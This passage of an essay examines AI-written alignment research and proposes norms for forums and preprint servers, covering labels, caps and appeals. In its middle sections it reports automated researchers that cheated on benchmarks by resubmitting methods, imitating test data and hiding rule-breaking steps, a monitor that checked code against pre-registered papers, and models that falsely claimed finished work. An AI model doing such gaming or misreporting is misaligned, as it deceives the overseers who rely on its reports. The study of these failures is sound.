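Other researchers can rerun an experiment if its code and data are public, and they can try the method on a new model. These checks catch invented results and many bugs. They do not establish that a test of deception measures what people mean by deception, or that a small model's behaviour predicts a large one's.

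A forecast can be checked once its date arrives. A common measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 50%. If the catastrophe happens, the scores come too late to help anyone. If it doesn't, they score 0.01 and 0.25, but that outcome was only 1.8 times as likely on the first forecast as on the second (90% against 50%), so it is weak evidence about who is the better forecaster. Readers need a record of many forecasts by the same person or model, which makes authorship important here.

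Conceptual arguments are the hardest to check. A reader can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but has to judge whether the premises are plausible and whether the author has missed a consideration that would change the conclusion. Chow made a related point in the mathematicians' debate when he regretted that proof assistants couldn't help with arXiv's flood of position papers.

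In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute describe this range as running from "crisp" tasks, for which experts agree on what counts as success, to "fuzzy" ones. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge, where, in the Rust guide's terms, wrong work doesn't look wrong. They put two central tasks of alignment research in this group: deciding what a test result implies about a more advanced system, and combining many uncertain results into one estimate of risk.

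### What automated researchers achieved in 2026

The best results so far are on well-defined tasks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 as an automated researcher on ten failures that benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five copies of the researcher worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model and used the score to choose its next attempt. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor.

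The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 would therefore score 0.75. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its arithmetic mean would be 53%. This discouraged methods that worked on only one test. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

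For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all of the open-ended simulated conversations. This is good evidence that the improvements were real and did not come from learning the tests.

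Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal and never saw a result, while the automated researchers could learn from failed attempts. The winning method was the best of roughly 150, so luck inflates its score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The result is more informative about cost. Five automated researchers working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960 (not counting the processors), while a single human idea could cost $1,200 at the $150 an hour that the people received.

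Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs by automated researchers and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some of the automated researchers resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules. Before training, each had to write a short paper describing its method, which it could not change after seeing the result, and a monitor compared the paper with the code. This made cheating easier to catch, and few forum posts, by people or by models, come with that much evidence.

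Agents have done worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results. Two cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest that writing and running the code is no longer the main obstacle.

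Models are also poor at judging which safety research is promising. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Vasco Grilo advises busy EA Forum readers to have a model pick out the posts worth reading, but these results suggest that would be unwise for research proposals. A model might still be useful for the easier job of filtering out posts with no substance.

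### Should good automated research carry a label?

Around the beginning of March 2026, shortly before LessWrong introduced its labelled content blocks, a commenter argued with a moderator about how the labels would affect automated alignment research. The commenter thought that people doing such research had to produce good work with a model and then persuade others to read it even though a model had written it. Good work should be enough, the commenter thought, especially since the people best at getting research out of models might not be the ones the community already knows. The commenter argued that a label would put weeks of careful work in the same category as the output of a lazy prompt, so people who could do the careful work would take it elsewhere.

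The moderator answered that LessWrong's rule concerned the text of posts and that the site had never prohibited using models for research. Much of the work behind a recent empirical post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had probably come from models, the moderator said, and this was "totally fine". The moderator asked the commenter to look through the rejected posts and consider whether unmarked LLM writing would improve the signal-to-noise ratio.

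The moderator also said that the models of the time probably could not produce automated alignment research at all, and certainly not so easily that having an expert verify the result and write it up would be a burden. If that changed, the community would have to rethink much more than its labels. The moderator gave a better than 80% chance that the change would come first from AI companies.

Five months later, Chen and colleagues showed that models could do one kind of alignment research with little human guidance. Starting a run from a human researcher's idea did not improve the results. Nobody can now use the moderator's claim in its general form to defend the rule, though the moderator may have been right in March, since the experiments may have used a stronger model than anyone had then. The forecast about companies did well, because two of the three people who wrote the paper were at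 Anthropic, one of them through its fellowship programme, and the third was at UC Berkeley. For open-ended questions, the moderator's doubts still fit the evidence from Kirgis and colleagues.

The moderator's argument about effort has also held up better than the claim about ability. If a model has done research that would have taken a person weeks, its user can spend a day checking the main result and describing it in their own words, and LessWrong won't then require a label. The commenter's second hurdle exists with or without a label. Barreto and Price had to persuade mathematicians to look at their proofs even in a field where a computer could check them.

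The commenter's case is stronger for research produced in bulk. Nobody will rewrite 150 short papers by hand, and readers who skip everything labelled as machine-written would miss the few that work. The commenter suggested letting established users stake some of their reputation on machine-written work. Users who repeatedly posted rubbish would overdraw their "trustworthy LLM use" account. This would give readers a reason to trust a post they hadn't read, but it wouldn't help the talented outsiders the commenter wanted to help. The commenter also argued for allowing up to 10% of posts to be LLM-written because the community might learn from them. How much it would learn depends on whether readers can recognise the good ones, which is easier for a training method with a benchmark score than for an argument about what goals advanced AI will have.

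### AI systems and the literature on their own safety

If models write a growing share of alignment research, they will influence what people believe about whether models are safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this research could mislead people even if no model intends it. They set aside the more obvious worry that a model with hidden goals would slant the research in its own favour.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that if developers train models by rewarding research that looks right to people, the errors that survive will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Models may also make mistakes that no person would, which reviewers won't think to look for. For example, an agent testing another model might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to that model. They also point out that current models misreport their work, citing developers' own tests on impossible coding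 tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can catch many such errors today, but Bowkis and colleagues expect this to become harder as the tasks do.

The errors may also be correlated, because copies of a model share the same training. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a system is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. But suppose half of each study's risk comes from one shared assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false and would make every study wrong if it were. Then the chance that all five are wrong is at least 5%, about 5,000 times as high. A reader who finds no mistake in any of the five could still be badly overconfident.

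Human researchers share assumptions too, and many of them work for the companies whose models they study. Bowkis and colleagues accept that all these errors occur in human research but argue that automation makes them worse. They base this on how models are trained, and nobody has yet measured how correlated the errors in AI-written alignment research are. The strongest reason to take their argument seriously before anyone does is that alignment researchers may not be able to correct a shared error the way physicists did when they abandoned the ether after experiments went against it. People who wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe may find out by deploying it.

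How much this matters depends on the kind of work. A biased model can't make Lean accept a false theorem, though it can choose a misleading definition. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods and also served as the monitor that approved the code. The monitor might have missed a problem if the two shared a blind spot, but the benchmark the researchers never saw gave a separate check. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 devised training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the result came close to the released model's scores on the same ten failures. A conceptual argument has no hidden benchmark. If an author develops one with Claude and a reader asks Claude whether it is sound, they have something closer to one opinion than two. The Rust Project warns its reviewers about this because models sometimes prefer their own output.

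Labels on machine-written text don't show when several people have taken their reasoning from the same model. Five LessWrong authors could each ask the same model whether some safety plan would work, accept its reasoning and write it up in their own words. None of the posts would need a label, and the detector would find nothing. It would look to a reader as if five people had reached the same conclusion independently, but all five conclusions would come from one source, as with Bob and Carol in TsviBT's example.

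## Which norms should alignment forums and preprint venues adopt?

Communities have tried or proposed nine main kinds of norm for machine-written contributions. Four questions help to compare them:

- Can moderators enforce the norm with evidence they can actually get?
- What does a wrong decision cost, and who bears the cost?
- Who has to do the checking?
- Will the norm still make sense when models are better?

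The last question is easy to neglect. MathOverflow based its policy partly on AI's failures with research-level questions, and that reason was out of date within a year.

### Comparing nine norms

| Norm | Evidence | Cost of a mistake | Who checks | With better models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on generated prose | Detector score | Author loses a publication | Moderators | Removes more good work |
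| Author declaration | Author's word | Honest authors lose readers | Authors | Says less as AI use spreads |
| Automatic graded label | Detector score | Author loses some readers | Software | Needs regular retesting |
| Marked section | Author's word, backed by a detector | Readers skip a good passage | Authors | Still works |
| Penalty for unchecked output | Invented references, leftover prompts | Suspension, often for co-authors too | Staff | Catches fewer people |
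| Rate limit | A count | Good papers wait | Software | Still works |
| Identity or endorsement | Documents, or a colleague's word | Outsiders can't publish | Staff or endorsers | Still works |
| Provenance record on request | Drafts, notes, recordings | Authors without records lose | Authors, then moderators | Easier to fake |
| Separate channel for AI-made research | Author's word | Good work goes unread | The channel's readers | More useful |

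Bans on generated prose do badly on most of these questions. NeurIPS used a detector to enforce one on position papers, but a detector score can't show whose ideas a paper contains. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) argues that blanket bans also lead people to hide their AI use. In ICML's survey, more than a fifth of those who said they had reviewed under its ban admitted using a model, which is consistent with that argument.

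*Rethinking Publication* (Lu, Karanjai and colleagues, 2026) points out that authors who disclose AI use risk stigma and get nothing in return. A venue could encourage disclosure by, for example, promising never to reject a paper over AI use that its authors declared and the venue's rules allowed.

Rate limits need the least evidence. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, argues that a cap also makes authors reveal which of their papers they think best. Suppose an author has *M* drafts, with quality spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, and may submit only the best *K*. The expected average quality of the submitted papers is

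1 − (*K* + 1) / (2(*M* + 1)).

With a cap of two, an author with four drafts submits papers averaging 0.70, and one with ten drafts submits papers averaging 0.86. Authors under the cap therefore select more strictly as models make drafts easier to produce, provided they can rank their own work. Lawford cites a study of ICML in which authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. Authors are much worse at absolute judgments. In a survey at another conference, the median author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but the actual acceptance rate was about 25%.

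Caps still exclude some good papers. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) simulated a conference that let each lead author submit only their two best papers. The cap saved 24% of reviewers' hours but kept out about 6% of the papers in the top 3%.

A fee would also reduce submissions. Lawford reports that the *California Management Review* introduced one in September 2026 because its caps had not been enough. But as authors accumulate drafts, the fee has to keep rising to hold submissions steady. In Lawford's model, eventually only the authors who least mind paying still submit. Independent alignment researchers would probably be among the first to stop submitting.

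Endorsements and similar requirements mostly burden newcomers. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated ICLR's new limit on unpublished authors, the limit saved about 4% of reviewing time. Authors who had just entered the field were 29% of all authors but led 76% of the blocked papers, and the blocked papers were about as good as the rest. The simulation assumes that newcomers are as able as everyone else. That is plausible for research students posting preprints but doubtful for a forum where many new accounts paste in a chatbot's output.

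Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, shows how newcomers can lose out even without a rule against them. In Kuhle's model, readers can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it unchecked, depending on the author's reputation (the probability that the author is right). If a correct result is worth *V*, a wrong one does damage *D*, and checking costs *c*, readers check authors whose reputations lie between

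*c*/*V* and 1 − *c*/*D*.

With *V* = 1 and *D* = 2, if the burden of checking, *c*, is 0.2, readers check every author between 0.2 and 0.9. If *c* is 0.5, they check only authors between 0.5 and 0.75, ignore those below that range and believe those above it. As writing gets easier, more papers compete for the same attention, which raises *c*. The range widens again only if checking gets easier faster than writing does. Norms that make posts quicker to check therefore help newcomers and expose more of famous authors' mistakes.

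### An example with 20 posts a day

In an example with invented numbers, a forum gets 20 posts a day from new users, and a moderator needs ten minutes to assess each one. Fifteen of the posts are machine-written, one of them good, and five are human-written, two of them good. The forum's detector catches 90% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones.

Over 100 days the forum gets 2,000 posts, of which 300 are good. With no rule, moderators spend 200 minutes a day if they assess every post. A label alone saves them no time if they still assess them all, and it doesn't remove any posts. However, 92 of the good posts carry the label and lose some readers as a result.

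Now suppose the software holds every flagged post unless its author appeals to a person. It holds 1,350 machine-written posts and five human-written ones, and leaves 645 for the moderators to review. If authors appeal half of the good held posts and a tenth of the others, moderators also get about 172 appeals. At ten minutes per post or appeal, this work takes 82 minutes a day. The forum loses 46 good posts, only one of them human-written.

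| Rule | Moderators' time per day | Good posts lost, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, every post assessed | 200 minutes | 0 |
| No rule, moderators stop after 82 minutes | 82 minutes | 177 |
| Label, every post assessed | 200 minutes | 0, but 92 lose readers |
| Detector hold with human appeal | 82 minutes | 46 |

A forum whose volunteers have 200 minutes a day should therefore use the label and read every post. If they have only 82 minutes and pick posts at random, the forum loses almost four times as many good posts with no rule as it does with the hold.

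The result depends heavily on who appeals. If every author does, moderators are back to spending 200 minutes a day, and an AI agent can appeal as easily as it can post. The result also depends on how good machine-written posts are. If five of the 15 were good, the hold would lose 226 good posts out of 700, even if the detector worked as well as before. A forum that adopts a hold should therefore regularly read a random sample of held posts to find out how many good ones it is losing.

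### Recommendations for discussion forums

People read a discussion forum partly to learn what the author thinks. Authors should therefore write their arguments and every sentence about their beliefs or experiences themselves, and put longer machine-written passages in marked sections. The *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* of web-platform-tests, a shared set of tests for web browsers, similarly lets contributors use a model to write code but requires them to write discussion themselves and to label and collapse any model output they include. In a comment on Tremlett and Francis's policy for the EA Forum, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who sometimes drafts with models, expected them to help least when authors need to convey exactly how sure they are.

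The marking should include a line of ordinary text. Many LessWrong readers missed the different font, and one commenter on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* complained that the block didn't show up at all in their feed reader.

Neel Nanda's objection, that readers will skip careful work if it is marked the same way as slop, is the hardest to answer. LessWrong's exemptions help authors the moderators already know. Other authors will lose some readers, and moderators have to accept that if they want to hear authors' own views.

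A forum should treat a dictated post as the author's own if the recording already contains the argument and the model only tidied the wording. Authors should keep the recording in case a detector flags the post. A post that meets this standard can still be poor. One LessWrong commenter dictated two-thirds of a long series, had Claude clean it up, and at first saw no drop in quality. The commenter later found the texts "basically useless" and started rewriting them by hand, because the dictation had left out explanations that other readers needed.

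Some posts fall between dictation and drafting. Avasthi wrote a post against arXiv's cap by ranting to Claude, having it organise the complaints, then arguing with it and revising the draft. A note at the top explains this, and readers learn more from it than they could from any label. A forum should show such a note beside its automatic label. An author could abuse an exemption for dictation by dictating one vague minute and letting the model invent the rest. Moderators would have to listen to the recording to catch this, so they should ask for it only when someone disputes a label.

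**Translation.** Authors should write in their own language, ask a model for a literal translation, and link to the original. On the EA Forum, the commenter titotal noted that readers naturally take unexplained machine writing for spam, so authors can protect themselves by saying that a model translated the post. A model could also have written the original, which moderators may not be able to read. They can run it through a detector, but detectors miss more machine text in languages other than English. It is still reasonable to trust the author, because the alternative is to exclude honest people for their English.

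Forums should also label long posts automatically, in broad bands, and show the labels both on the posts and in lists of posts. Tremlett and Francis are considering a filter for AI-assisted posts, which would let readers choose whether to see them without making moderators delete anything. Labels will still flag some honest authors and miss people who use a humanizer, but these errors are tolerable as long as a labeled author loses only readers.

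Labels cover only wording, so if a model supplied a post's central argument, the author should say so in a sentence and name the model. Nobody can verify this statement, and honest authors may lose readers by making it, so moderators should never penalise authors for what they disclose in it. Even if only some authors comply, readers will less often mistake one model's opinion for the opinions of several people.

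### Newcomers, appeals and error rates on forums

If moderators can't read everything, they should hold new users' long posts that score near the maximum, and tell the author at once how to appeal. Authors should be able to appeal without personal connections. They could send a dated draft, notes, a recording or the original-language text. Someone who has none of these could explain in a few sentences what the post claims and what would show it to be wrong, then answer a moderator's question.

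A chatbot can write that explanation too, so this appeal will get weaker as models improve. Limiting each account to one appeal a month would slow agents down, though not someone who opens many accounts. For doubtful cases, moderators could offer a five-minute call, which is harder to fake for now. The call should stay optional because it takes time and puts off people who are shy, anonymous or uncomfortable speaking English.

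Newcomers could also avoid the queue by posting a quick take first, as an EA Forum reader suggested. If a moderator can judge a 200-word version in two minutes, they can sort 20 in 40 minutes without a detector. Some arguments don't fit in 200 words, and a short version can hide the step that fails, but it only has to show whether the longer post is worth ten minutes.

Label requirements should apply to established members too. But a forum can reasonably publish their posts without a hold, since it can judge them by their earlier work and they have a reputation to lose. This favours insiders, as Kuhle's model predicts, so newcomers should be able to earn the same treatment with two or three good posts or comments. On the Alignment Forum, a member who promotes an outsider's post should be willing to answer questions about its argument. Members may then promote fewer posts, but readers would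 know that somebody in the field had understood each promoted post.

Every forum that uses a detector should publish its error rates twice a year and after each version change. It can run the detector on its own posts from before ChatGPT to estimate the false positive rate. If the detector flags none of 2,000 old posts, the true rate on such posts is probably below 0.15%. The forum should also publish how many posts it held, how many authors appealed, how many won and how long they waited. In its statement, openRxiv commits to re-evaluating its screening tools regularly, but not to publishing the results.

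Publishing the false positive rate would hardly help people evade the detector, although publishing the threshold would, and authors on the EA Forum can already test drafts against the labels. A more serious problem is that old posts don't show how often the detector flags people who have picked up a chatbot's writing habits. Appeals give some evidence about those people, but many of them will leave without appealing.

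### Recommendations for preprint venues

Who phrased a paper matters less on a preprint server, because readers there mainly need to know whether they can rely on the contents. A server should allow machine-written text and hold the authors responsible for every claim. arXiv's penalty for unchecked machine output is worth copying because it requires clear evidence. A server should also publish how many authors it suspends and how many win on appeal.

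Better models will invent fewer references but still misdescribe real ones. In the long run, this is a bigger problem than the workload Reese Richardson warned of in Times Higher Education. Screeners could therefore check a random sample of a suspect paper's citations against the sources. If a fifth of the citations don't support what the paper says, ten random checks will find at least one such error 89% of the time. The ten checks might take half an hour, so they suit papers that software has already flagged.

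Authors should also state whether a model supplied hypotheses, proofs, data or the conceptual framework. The server can ask about each separately so that authors don't just say they used AI to polish the text. It should request a provenance record only when there is a specific doubt. *Inspectable AI for Science* proposes documenting the AI system as part of the research, so that readers can inspect its configuration and origin as they would a dataset's. This works well for an experiment that someone can rerun. For a conceptual paper, a server should treat the record as support for the author's account, never as proof of it.

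A monthly cap is reasonable while screeners are overloaded, but it should count each paper against every co-author, not just the submitter. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (2026) develops a "harmonic" quota for co-authored papers. According to Lawford, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* adopted a version of this rule in July 2026, after submissions tripled in a year. The *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* will limit authors to three submissions a year from 2027, with no more than two desk rejections.

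Avasthi's objection that a cap slows down honest, productive researchers applies to all these rules. A server can reduce the harm by raising the limit for authors whose papers pass screening and lowering it for those with repeated rejections. That would put more of the burden on the authors who cause most of the work. Adjusting limits this way would also discourage unusual papers, so a rejection should count against an author only if the paper was careless, not if it was outside the server's scope.

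### Conceptual and governance papers

Alignment preprint venues should not copy arXiv's rule that position papers must pass peer review before they are posted. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that humans wrote most of the papers the rule blocks or delays in the category that covers much of AI governance. Waiting for peer review can also delay a comment on a draft law until after the vote, when it is of little use.

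Kuhle also objects that requiring peer review first brings reviewers' biases into a record that was supposed to be open. Suppose that careful papers on a yes-or-no question are right 80% of the time, independently of one another, and that a model's answer is wrong. Most papers still give the right answer as long as fewer than 37.5% copy the model. If AI reviewers let through only half of the papers that disagree with the model, that limit drops to about 17%. Real reviewers are not so simple, and few alignment questions have such clear answers. But a field that studies whether AI systems are safe has good reason to keep dissenting papers visible.

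Screeners still need a way to cope with the number of papers. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that an AI draft a short four-part summary of each conference paper (the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence) and that the paper's authors correct it. Readers would rank the summaries in sets of ten, and only the finalists would get full reviews. In their simulation, this process took a little over half the expert hours of ordinary reviewing and accepted 95.5% of the papers that ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% under today's process.

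A preprint server could use one-page summaries to decide which papers to examine closely. For a conceptual paper, the summary should list the main premises, the closest earlier work, and what would change the author's mind. The simulation assumes that one reader's ranking of a summary is about as accurate as one full review, which is optimistic when an argument's weak premise appears late in the paper. Screeners should therefore not reject a paper based on its summary alone.

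Survey papers need a stricter standard. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) recommends tougher review for them, with a detector score as one factor among several. Tougher review suits surveys better than position papers because a screener can check a survey against the works it describes. Junior researchers often write surveys to learn a field, and a strict standard will keep some of theirs off the preprint server, but they can still post them on a forum or a personal page.

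### Outsiders and AI-made papers on preprint servers

Every paper needs a real person who takes responsibility for it. The server should verify that person's identity but not require them to have an employer. An endorsement from someone who has read the paper is useful evidence, but a newcomer who can't get one should be able to ask a screener to read the one-page summary instead. This route will attract people whom every endorser has refused, so the server may have to limit each person using it to one paper at a time. Verification could deter an employee who wants to criticise an AI company, unless the server keeps the name private and publishes the paper under a pseudonym.

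Research that AI systems produce in bulk should have its own channel. Lu and colleagues propose reserving places in existing venues for openly automated work. Reviewers would learn from these papers what current systems can do, and could grade other submissions by whether an automated system could have produced them at the time. *AICID* (2026) proposes giving each AI researcher an identifier linked to the human responsible for it. A server could use these identifiers to send papers to the right channel. *aiXiv* (2025) describes the Agents4Science conference, where AI reviewers assessed every paper and people reviewed the top-ranked ones.

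For alignment, such a channel should start with work that comes with a machine-checked proof, or with code and tests that others can rerun. The 150 or so training methods behind each of the best results in Chen and colleagues' experiments would fit there, since readers could sort them by score. Nobody has a comparable way to sort 150 machine-written essays on the goals of future AI, and models are still poor at judging safety proposals. Authors will avoid a low-status channel and submit to the main server under their own names, so the channel needs an advantage to attract them, such as freedom from the monthly cap.

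### If only the content matters

Some researchers don't think readers should care who wrote a text. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) proposes replacing papers with a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of unlimited length. People would read the brief to judge whether the work is worthwhile and convincing, and models would rerun the code and recompute the statistics in the appendix. Kostakos drafted parts of the proposal with a model and tells readers that, under the proposal, they should not care.

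On this view, a forum would drop marked sections and the special treatment of dictation and translation. It would show labels only if they helped people find good posts. The hold on newcomers' posts would depend entirely on how many of those posts were bad, and the forum would have to end it once machine-written posts were about as good as the others.

The recommendations for preprint venues would hardly change. Authors would still have to check their output, screeners would still have limited time, and outsiders would still need a way to contribute. Disclosing that a model supplied the central argument would also remain useful, because it helps readers tell whether several papers reached a conclusion independently.

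Kostakos's scheme also lacks a way to check conceptual arguments, which is where alignment research most needs help. An essay would go into the appendix in full, but models can't verify a conceptual argument by rerunning anything, and the human reviewers would judge only the brief. Somebody would still have to read the essay and work out whether its premises are true.
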